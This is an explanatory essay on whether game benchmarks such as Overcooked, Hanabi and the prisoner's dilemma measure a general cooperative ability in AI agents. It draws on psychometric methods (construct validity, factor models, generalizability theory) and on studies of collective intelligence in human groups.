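# Is There a General Cooperative Ability in AI Agents That Game Benchmarks Can Measure?

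## What a general cooperative ability would mean, and what a game score records

Cooperative ability is how well an agent achieves joint gains with others when it is trying to. An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a controller that has learned a video game by trial and error or a large language model that can send messages and run software. Researchers measure cooperative ability mostly with games, because a game has fixed rules and a score. People often treat a good score as a sign of how the agent would cooperate elsewhere, but that inference holds only if there is a general cooperative ability that an agent carries across games and partners.

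Overcooked is a standard test that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, from a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in each of five kitchens. In Counter Circuit, where passing onions over a counter works better than carrying them round it, agents averaged 163 points when paired with a copy of themselves and 59 when paired with one of the other nine. In Cramped Room, where the main difficulty is avoiding collisions, the averages were 259 and 257.

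Carroll and colleagues used total reward as a proxy for coordination ability. By that measure, the Cramped Room agents are excellent cooperators, even with strangers. But Gessler and colleagues also looked at how the agents from the 2019 study played Cramped Room with a human partner. When the human left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could perform every step needed for the next soup.

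### Kinds of game and kinds of partner

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. At one end are common-interest games such as Overcooked, where all players receive the same reward, so any failure comes from a lack of skill or coordination. At the other end are games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. Most games lie in between and have mixed motives. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, two players who both cooperate get 1 each, two who both defect get 0, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while the other player loses 0.5. A player always scores half a point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators.

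A partner's mistakes matter more when the players' interests agree, as a small example from Carroll and colleagues shows. In a game of pure conflict, an agent that assumes its human opponent will make the best reply expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the common-interest version, the agent aims for a joint prize of 8, but the human makes the wrong move and both get 1.

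The choice of training partner therefore matters. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by reward in a shared environment. Its simplest form is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, as Gessler and colleagues did with their ten cooks. If J(a, b) is the average score when policy a takes the first seat and policy b the second, self-play training searches for the pair with the highest J(a, b). Cross-play measures J(a, b′), where b′ comes from a different run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposed cross-play as a cheap substitute for tests with people.

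The goal behind the test is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without any practice together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a setting in which the parties may agree on a learning rule in advance but must then train separately, without sharing even a random seed. Researchers now test agents with several kinds of partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports results in the same five kitchens with separately trained agents and programs that imitate recorded human play, and in two of the kitchens with people as well.

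A drop in score from self-play to cross-play often has a cause other than a missing cooperative ability. Gessler and colleagues retrained their cooks in self-play, but started each episode from a position that had come up when cooks from different training runs played together. The retrained cooks never practised with partners from other runs, so they could not settle on shared habits with them. The gap still fell from 104 points to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 61 to 8 in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can serve a dish alone. Much of the apparent failure to coordinate was therefore a failure to cope with unfamiliar positions. This does not explain the whole drop, since 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained in Coordination Ring.

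### Ability, disposition and general capability

Cooperative disposition is how willing an agent is to choose the action that benefits the group when a selfish action would benefit it more. It differs from cooperative ability because it describes what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* makes this distinction for researchers seeking the foundation's funding. General capability is what an agent's scores on many non-social tests have in common.

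A prisoner's dilemma score mostly records disposition, because choosing between two options with stated payoffs takes little skill. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano understood the rules, since its reasoning identified defection as the dominant strategy, which is correct for a single round. The same 25 models averaged between 0.62 and 0.85 in the coordination games. That average is only a rough guide to coordination skill because it includes matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, but one game in six can hardly explain the contrast with the prisoner's dilemma. A higher cooperation rate is also not a better score, because an agent that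 always cooperates is easy to exploit. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism for that reason.

Hanabi is close to the reverse case. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed this card game as a test for AI. Players see everyone's hand but their own, and the team tries to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a shared score of at most 25. Players learn about their own cards from hints, which are limited and may name only a colour or a number. Nobody gains by holding back, so willingness to cooperate hardly affects the score. Differences in score mostly reflect skill at choosing hints and working out why a partner gave one. For example, if a partner identifies a single card as red when a number hint would have revealed more, the player can infer that the red card is worth playing now.

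Ability at Hanabi is not general cooperative ability. The best five-player average in Bard and colleagues' comparison, 24.89, came from a hand-written program that uses an arithmetic code to pack information about several hands into each hint. All five players are copies of the program and know the code in advance, which a stranger would not. Agents that learn by self-play also invent codes. In one example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left, whatever its colour. One of Bard and colleagues' learning methods averaged 22.73 in two-player games with its own training partners, but teams drawn from separate training runs scored barely above zero. Bard and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether their best two-player learner was a general advance or "just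 being good at Hanabi".

General capability affects both kinds of score, since reading rules, remembering moves and planning ahead help almost everywhere. This creates a problem for test designers, which Cecilia Tilli describes in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. Results from simple dilemmas generalise badly, and those dilemmas are probably in language models' training data. But in complex scenarios it is hard to tell cooperativeness from reasoning skill.

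An experiment can sometimes test the components separately. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a language model pieces of information that the others needed, and told them all to maximise total revenue. A copy neither lost nor gained anything by sending a piece. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible output. When software answered every request automatically, so that o3 had only to ask and to submit finished tasks, output rose to 95%. When software did the asking and o3 had only to answer, output was 15%. o3 had the skill but failed to help, even though it had nothing to gain by withholding information. Results for the smaller o3-mini make the separation less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and reached 50% of the best possible output, but fell to 17% when software did the asking. That drop could as easily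 come from trouble handling many requests as from unwillingness.

### What a score belongs to

The 163 points in Counter Circuit came from two copies of one agent. They might describe that agent, or the pair as a group, or nothing wider than this agent with this partner in this kitchen. A simple equation keeps the possibilities apart. Let y be the score of agent a with partner p in game g:

y(a, p, g) = m + A(a) + P(p) + G(g) + M(a, p, g)

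Here m is the overall average, A is what the agent adds regardless of partner or game, P and G are the corresponding effects of the partner and the game, and M is the remainder, which is specific to the combination of agent, partner and game. A general cooperative ability requires differences in A that are large compared with M. Self-play in a single game cannot reveal these differences, because the partner changes whenever the agent does and the game stays the same.

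To attribute a score to one agent, an evaluator has to vary its team-mates. Bard and colleagues recommend drawing them from a pool that the agent's designers have not seen. For larger teams, they would fill all the other seats with copies of one pool member, because two different members might work badly together and lower the score through no fault of the agent being tested. Yadav and colleagues report totals for groups of ten identical models, which do not show how one o3 would do among nine agents running other models. Psychologists who study human teams have treated the group as the unit of measurement and proposed a collective intelligence factor for it.

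Scores also depend on which agents are paired. Cross-play scores in Counter Circuit had a mean of 59 and a standard deviation of 57, because a few pairs of cooks worked well together while many failed completely. The cooperation rates that Affonso reports also depend on the other player. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after the other player had cooperated and in 4.5% after a defection. It nearly always cooperated in the first round, so if those rates held against a partner who always defected, its cooperation rate would fall from 71.5% to about 14% over ten rounds.

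*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness (also called a scaffold), the code that builds the model's prompts, keeps its memory and calls its tools. An agent's score may change when the harness changes, even if the model stays the same.

### A definition across games and partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) gives the most explicit definition of a general cooperative ability, written for a contest between language model agents. It adapts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's account of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, an agent has cooperative intelligence to the extent that it achieves mutual gains across a wide range of environments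 and co-players.

Each test scenario G combines a substrate E (the rules and setting), a background population of fixed co-players with strategy ρ, and one of two modes. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent form the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating alongside a few players of another kind. In visitor mode, the tested agent is in the minority and has to adapt to how the others play. Each agent π gets a score s(G, π) in every scenario.

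A test of general cooperative ability depends heavily on which other agents it includes. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) considers an older definition of social intelligence as performing well in the context of other agents, and objects that success among bacteria or sea sponges would hardly qualify. Smith and colleagues address this objection by modelling background players on human habits such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. But their score, the share of players who end up choosing cooperative strategies, combines ability with disposition, so an agent that cannot find a good deal may score the same as one that finds it and declines.

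Anyone can average s(G, π) over a set of scenarios, even if the scores are unrelated. A decathlon total, for example, combines running and throwing results without showing that they reflect one skill. The definition specifies what to measure but does not establish whether a single trait lies behind the result.

### Four hypotheses

If AI agents have a single general cooperative ability, those that do well in one cooperative game would tend to do well in very different ones, and with partners they have never met. This pattern would have to hold after controlling for general capability. Training on a few cooperative games should also raise scores on unseen ones while barely changing scores on non-social tests. The idea has serious backing, since Dafoe and colleagues say that humans evolved an increasingly general cooperative intelligence, but they offer this as a view of human history, not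 as a measurement.

Their own framework fits a second hypothesis just as well, that there are several separate cooperative abilities. They list understanding other agents, communicating, making commitments and building institutions, and show that different games require different abilities. In their version of the Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, one who goes alone loses 1.2, and one who hunts hare gets 0 regardless. Saying "stag" is enough to solve it, because a hunter who expects the other to believe him does best by hunting stag. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve, talk isn't enough, and a driver needs some way to commit himself to not swerving. If the abilities are separate, scores should cluster by the abilities the games require, with high correlations within clusters and weak ones between them. Some correlations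 might even be negative. Reasoning about what others believe about one's own beliefs is useful in Hanabi, but in a prisoner's dilemma of known length the same kind of reasoning leads players to defect in the last round, therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first.

Cooperation scores may measure only general capability. If so, they would rise and fall with scores in mathematics or coding, and scores on different cooperative games would be unrelated after controlling for general capability. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) shows how easily this hypothesis can be confused with the first. A small language model trained on Hanabi data improved at other cooperative tasks, as expected if there were a general cooperative trait. But it also improved at reasoning about time and following instructions, which have little to do with cooperation.

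The remaining hypothesis is that the scores reflect skill specific to each game. The five-player Hanabi program is the clearest example, because it earns a nearly perfect cooperative score using a code that has no use outside the game. If most agents are like it, success in one game should predict little about success in another, and gains from training should disappear when the rules or partners change. The contrast between Counter Circuit and Cramped Room seems to support this hypothesis, but the evidence is weak because practice from a wider range of positions removed more than half of the Counter Circuit gap.

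A model with a generous disposition may choose the cooperative option in a dozen mixed-motive games, and its scores will correlate across them even if no common skill produced them. Generosity is a much less plausible explanation for correlated scores in common-interest games, where players share a reward, so the strongest evidence for a general ability comes from these games when the agent plays with partners it has not met.

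## How a trait is inferred from test scores

Researchers can't observe a cooperative ability directly. They observe game results, such as soups delivered or cards stacked, and infer an ability that the agent carries from one game to the next. Psychologists call such an inferred attribute a construct, and they have argued for most of a century about when a test score is good evidence of one. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) established the standard framework for that debate.

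A tester who wants to predict some outcome, called the criterion, can check how well test scores correlate with it. This is criterion validity. For example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may still predict something the employer does care about. A tester who cares about the tested behaviour itself can define a universe of tasks and sample from it systematically, which gives content validity. Construct validity is needed when no outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality being tested. This is true of cooperative ability, because success in a shared kitchen, in a negotiation or in a software team would define it only partly.

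Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but it doesn't show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Further results favour anxiety. X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but it hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, as it should if it measured ambition.

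A construct gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations, some strong and some close to zero. For cooperative ability, the predictions might be that an agent with high ability scores well with unfamiliar partners in several common-interest games, that these scores are only weakly related to scores on solitary puzzles, and that any real team the agent joins gets better results. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong. Even if every prediction holds, the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

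Cronbach and Meehl also wanted testers to estimate how valid a test is, and showed how to set rough bounds. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, that suggests a lower bound of 36% for the share that does reflect creativity, so that share lies between 36% and 84%. By the same arithmetic, if cooperative ability is by definition separate from general capability, and a game score correlates 0.7 with general capability, then at least 49% of the score's reliable variance reflects something other than cooperative ability.

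### Several traits, each measured in several games

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out this reasoning as a grid of traits and methods. They pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so two tests may correlate because they share either one. To separate the effect of the trait from that of the method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

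Suppose that a researcher measures cooperation and planning in a kitchen game and a card game. Cooperation is the team's score with unfamiliar partners. Planning is the agent's score in a solo version of the same game, which for the card game means playing every hand face up. With invented correlations, the grid might look like this, with the reliability of each score (its correlation with a repeat of the same test) in brackets:

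| | Kitchen: cooperation | Kitchen: planning | Cards: cooperation | Cards: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: cooperation | (0.85) | | | |
| Kitchen: planning | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Cards: cooperation | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Cards: planning | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske first check the correlations between different measures of the same trait, here 0.55 for cooperation and 0.60 for planning. Correlations well above zero are evidence of convergent validity. These same-trait correlations should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor game (0.20 and 0.25), and preferably higher than those between different traits in the same game (0.45 and 0.40). Both comparisons test discriminant validity, which is whether the measures distinguish one trait from another. Campbell and Fiske also expect the traits to correlate with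 one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this requires at least three traits.

Either of two changes to the grid would reverse the conclusion. If the 0.55 fell to 0.15, agents that cooperate well in the kitchen game would be little better than others at cooperating in the card game, and the kitchen score would mostly measure skill at the kitchen game. If the 0.20 and 0.25 both rose to 0.55, kitchen teamwork would predict solo card play as well as it predicts card teamwork. There would then be no evidence that cooperation is a separate trait, even with a correlation of 0.55 between the two teamwork scores.

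An early test of social intelligence had a problem close to the second failure. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data that R. L. Thorndike had published in 1936, comparing parts of this test with parts of a test of mental alertness. Three social subtests, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another. Their correlations with alertness subtests of a different type were slightly higher, averaging 0.33. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data completely failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

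Measuring two things with the same method can make them appear to share a trait when they don't. In one study, interviewers rated 57 people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses, and the two ratings correlated 0.64. That figure alone could suggest a general attitude to authority. But when one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.08. Similarly, if two prisoner's dilemmas are presented to a language model in the same format, with the same prompt and payoff table, a high correlation between them may reflect how the model reads payoff tables rather than a tendency to cooperate.

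### The one-factor model

With more than a handful of games, researchers usually summarise the correlations with a factor model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the general version for language models as x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of test scores, f its unobserved traits, L the loadings that connect the two, and e the error peculiar to each test. A general cooperative ability would be the special case with a single trait:

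x(i) = λ(i) f + e(i)

Here x(i) is an agent's score in game i, f is its level of the trait and λ(i) is the game's loading. If researchers rescale the scores and the trait to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to the trait and to one another, the correlation between games i and j is the average of x(i) times x(j). Multiplying out gives λ(i)λ(j) times the average of f², which is 1, plus three terms containing errors, which average zero. So the correlation is just λ(i)λ(j). Three games with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate as follows:

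- Games 1 and 2: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Games 1 and 3: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Games 2 and 3: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers start with the correlations and work back to the loadings. The loading of game 1 is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8, and similar formulas give the other two. But three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so a one-factor model of three games fits whether or not it is true. Adding a fourth game makes the one-factor model testable. If the fourth game's loading is 0.5, it should correlate 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with games 1, 2 and 3. Certain products of correlations should also be equal, such as 0.56 × 0.30 and 0.48 × 0.35, which are both 0.168. If the data depart from this pattern by more than chance would explain, the model needs more than one factor.

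A model that passes still doesn't identify what its factor measures. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, given in words and in pictures, in which a general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the systematic variance. The factor might have been practical competence, perhaps picked up in industrial workshops. It might equally have been conscientiousness or practice with multiple-choice answer sheets, either of which would raise every score. Campbell and Fiske called such a factor uninterpretable until someone adds traits and methods that differ more from one another.

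### When general capability explains the correlation

When AI agents' scores on different cooperative games correlate, the obvious alternative explanation to a cooperative trait is general capability. Suppose two cooperative games correlate 0.5 across a set of agents, which looks like decent convergent validity, and each correlates 0.7 with a measure of general capability. If capability were the only thing linking the games, they would correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so capability accounts for nearly all of the observed correlation.

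The partial correlation expresses this as one number. It removes from each game score the part that capability predicts and correlates what remains. For games A and B and capability C, the formula is

r(AB·C) = [r(AB) − r(AC) r(BC)] / √([1 − r(AC)²][1 − r(BC)²])

which here gives (0.5 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.02. Two games that seemed to confirm each other share almost nothing beyond general capability.

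The correction is only as good as the capability measure. Suppose the researcher has a rough index that correlates 0.8 with true capability. Each game would then correlate 0.56 with the index, and the partial correlation would be (0.5 − 0.314) / (1 − 0.314), or about 0.27. The researcher could mistake this for evidence of a modest cooperative ability, even though the agents are the same. The researcher could also underestimate cooperative ability if the index includes questions about what other people believe or intend, because controlling for it would remove some of what makes an agent a good partner.

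Small samples also make a trait harder to infer. Affonso tested 25 models. With that many unrelated models, a partial correlation of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.42, so researchers could not distinguish an absence of cooperative ability from a moderate amount of it.

### How many games and partners are enough

Correlations between pairs of games ignore partners, which matter a great deal. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach later helped to develop, accounts for both games and partners. It divides the remainder, M, in the earlier equation for y(a, p, g) into parts. One part is agent-by-game variance, which arises when some agents do unusually well in certain games whoever the partner is. Another is agent-by-partner variance, which arises when some agents do unusually well with certain partners whatever the game. The residual is everything else, including luck.

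If every agent plays every game with every partner, then a hard game or a poor partner lowers all the averages equally and does not affect how the agents rank. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the agents' average scores that belongs to the agents themselves:

E = V(agent) / [V(agent) + V(agent × game)/n + V(agent × partner)/k + V(residual)/(nk)]

where n is the number of games and k the number of partners. It is also roughly the correlation to expect if the whole study were repeated with new games and new partners from the same pools. Suppose that the four variances, in the order of the formula, are 1, 3, 1 and 5:

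| Games | Partners | Combinations per agent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 0.58 |

For five games and four partners, the denominator is 1 + 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.1, so the coefficient is 1/2.1, or about 0.48. Quadrupling the number of games takes as much play as quadrupling the number of partners but raises the coefficient more, because agents differ more from game to game than from partner to partner. With only five games, the coefficient could not exceed 0.625 however many partners were added.

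With real agents, partners may sometimes matter more than games, as the wide spread of cross-play scores in Counter Circuit suggests. If the agent-by-game variance were 1 and the agent-by-partner variance 3, sixteen partners and five games would give a reliability of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for four partners and twenty games. An evaluator needs a pilot study to find out which variance is larger.

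The calculation also assumes that the games are a fair sample of those to which the evaluator wants to generalise. Twenty variants of the prisoner's dilemma would produce a high coefficient, but it would apply only to similar games. The coefficient also measures only consistency across games. An agent that does well in every game because it reads rules carefully has a high agent effect, so a study can reach a coefficient of 0.9 by measuring general capability rather than cooperative ability.

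### Positive correlations without a single cause

Scores on human mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern called the positive manifold. In 1904, Charles Spearman explained this pattern by a single general ability, now called g. If cooperation scores show the same pattern, a general cooperative ability will be the natural explanation, but psychologists know of at least two others that don't require a single cause.

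In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Godfrey Thomson used dice throws to imitate test scores and argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with a general ability and with its absence. He proposed that each test draws on many small elements and that different tests share some of them.

For example, suppose four games depend on six unrelated and equally important skills, such as timing, giving hints and remembering a partner's moves, and each skill matters in a different pair of games. Every game then draws on three skills and shares one with each of the other games, so all the correlations are 1/3. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.58 fits these correlations perfectly and passes the test of matching products. Yet no skill affects more than two games, and the "general factor" does not correspond to anything inside the agent.

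*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that Thomson's model can match the correlations of any factor model arbitrarily closely, so correlations alone cannot distinguish the two, however much data is collected. *Measuring mental capacity* likewise finds that an updated version of Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

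Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck criticized Thomson's theory. They argued that some very narrow tests load heavily on g, although the theory implies they should draw on few elements, and that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, although the theory predicts general ones. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that the theory restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and notes that Thomson himself did not offer it as a description of how the mind physically works. These objections concern human minds and do not weaken the statistical point that a well-fitting factor may have no single cause.

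Another explanation, from van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, is that abilities help one another to grow. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The authors borrowed their equations from models of ecosystems. Each process x(i) grows towards its own limit K(i), and every other process adds a boost:

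dx(i)/dt = a(i) x(i) [1 − x(i)/K(i)] + a(i) Σ M(i,j) x(j) x(i)/K(i)

where a(i) is the speed of growth and M(i,j) is how much process j helps process i. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, and drew all the limits independently, so that nobody had a general advantage. With every M set to zero, the processes ended up uncorrelated. With every M set to 0.05, the correlations came out close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well.

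The algebra shows where those correlations come from. When growth stops, each process equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other 15 processes. Solving the 16 equations together gives

x(i) = [K(i) + 0.2 × (the sum of all 16 limits)] / 1.05

The processes correlate at about 0.51 because they all share the sum, but the sum is not a single underlying ability. One person may have a high total because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language, and the factor model would give both the same g.

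There is little evidence that human intelligence develops this way. If abilities start out separate and become linked because growth in one promotes growth in others, the general factor should grow stronger through childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested for that trend in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly, until about age ten, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. The study did not confirm the theory, though the paper reports important limitations.

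Experiments can separate the three explanations better than correlations can. If one general ability underlies the scores, raising it should improve the score on every game in proportion to that game's loading. In the example with six skills, training one skill should improve scores on exactly two games. If skills help one another to grow, training one should gradually improve the rest as learning continues. Psychologists can rarely intervene on people this precisely, but researchers can retrain an AI agent and test it again.

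### Related models are not independent cases

All these methods treat each agent as independent evidence, but language models are often related. Developers release several sizes of one model, train new versions from old ones and reuse the same data, so models in one family tend to have similar strengths. If one family is good at both kitchen games and card games and another is bad at both, scores on the two games will correlate across thirty models from those families, even though there are only two independent cases.

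Suppose that 30 models come from five families of six, and that scores in each of two games correlate 0.8 between members of the same family. By a standard approximation, the 30 models provide about as much information about the correlation between the games as 30 / (1 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.8), or roughly seven, independent models. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 with seven independent models, compared with 0.36 with 30.

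Kearns gives further reasons to doubt that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of models changes quickly, so a factor found one year may not reappear the next. An earlier factor study of a public leaderboard cut its sample from 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-duplicates, but many of the remaining models are still related to each other.

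### Validity in language model benchmarks

Few designers of benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, carry out checks of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Designers had defined what they meant to measure in 78.2% of the benchmarks, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, designers treated the target as a composite of several abilities, which makes a single total hard to interpret unless each ability is also scored separately.

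Of the benchmark papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks were realistic. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others aimed at something similar, which is the minimum for showing convergent validity. When comparing models, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so most readers could not tell whether one model's lead over another was larger than chance would produce. The reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect) on the 46 papers that two people read.

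Bean and colleagues also found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their questions only from easily obtained sources, and another 27.0% did so in part. In their example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score is weak evidence of performance with large numbers, where language models struggle. Cooperative games have the same weakness. Overcooked and Hanabi became AI tests after succeeding as entertainment, and nobody sampled them from a defined set of cooperative situations.

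Researchers who have a large set of benchmark scores must still decide how to infer abilities from it. Kearns compares two established approaches. Latent factor models, following Spearman, infer abilities from the correlations between scores, without using the language model's size. Scaling laws predict performance from size, because performance improves fairly predictably as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and computing power. A recent variant, observational scaling laws, reduces many scores to a few principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to capture as much variance as possible, and uses them to predict other benchmarks. Principal components have no error term, so a quirk in the wording of one benchmark counts as part of a model's ability.

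Kearns combines the two approaches in a structured capabilities model, in which a model's size influences its unobserved abilities, which produce its scores with some error. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks, ranging from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns concludes that this general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

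Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell only to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size, so most of the positive correlation had some other source. Rescaling the scores to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped rise in performance was enough to split the dominant factor, even when size was left out of the model. In that version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, compared with 41%, 36% and 14% in the combined model, which also included size. Anyone who looks for a general factor in cooperation scores should therefore check whether it still appears when the scores are rescaled.

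Measures of fit also conflicted. The versions without size reproduced the correlations slightly better, but those with size scored better on two standard indices that penalise complexity. Both indices are calculated as if the 4,395 models were independent, although the leaderboard's entries came from only 64 architectures and Kearns removed none of the near-duplicates.

In a harder test, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 tasks, but the difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, which involved working out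 when someone could have gone somewhere.

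## Factor studies of human groups

Psychologists have looked for a general factor in teamwork by giving human groups a varied set of tasks, correlating the scores and fitting the one-factor model. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, reported such a factor and named it collective intelligence, or c, by analogy with Spearman's g. They define c as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. This is broader than cooperative ability, because a group can score well through good teamwork or through the cleverness of its members. c is also a property of a particular group rather than of any individual member.

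### The original studies

Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in 192 groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, judged a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a text as a team. The researchers chose these tasks to cover a standard classification of group work into generating ideas, choosing answers, negotiating and executing. Each member also took an intelligence test alone, and at the end each group played checkers against a computer.

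All ten correlations between the five tasks were positive, ranging from 0.12 (brainstorming and moral reasoning) to 0.50 (puzzles and typing), with a mean of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. A group's c score, which is a weighted sum of its task scores, correlated 0.52 with its result at checkers, while the average intelligence of its members correlated only 0.18. With 40 groups, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.25 to 0.72 for c and from −0.14 to 0.47 for intelligence. The typing score alone correlated 0.44 with checkers, so c predicted the result only a little better than its best single task did.

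The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, some of which did ten tasks instead of five. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance. The later task was to design and build a house, a garage and a pool with limited materials under strict building rules. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) gives the correlation between c and this task as 0.28, about half the figure for checkers.

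Woolley and colleagues also gave the building task to 63 people working alone. Intelligence correlated 0.33 with their results, but a group's average intelligence correlated only 0.18 with its results. Averaging could produce most of this drop, so the lower correlation does not necessarily show that intelligence matters less in a team. Among randomly formed groups of three, average intelligence has only a third of the variance that intelligence has among individuals. If a point of intelligence helps a group as much as it helps a person, and all other influences add as much variance as they do among individuals, the correlation would fall from 0.33 to about 0.20.

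Across both studies, c correlated 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the highest scorer. The correlation was stronger (0.26) with the members' average score on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of social perceptiveness in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. Among the groups that wore recording badges, those in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores (c correlated −0.41 with the variance in speaking turns). Groups with more women scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

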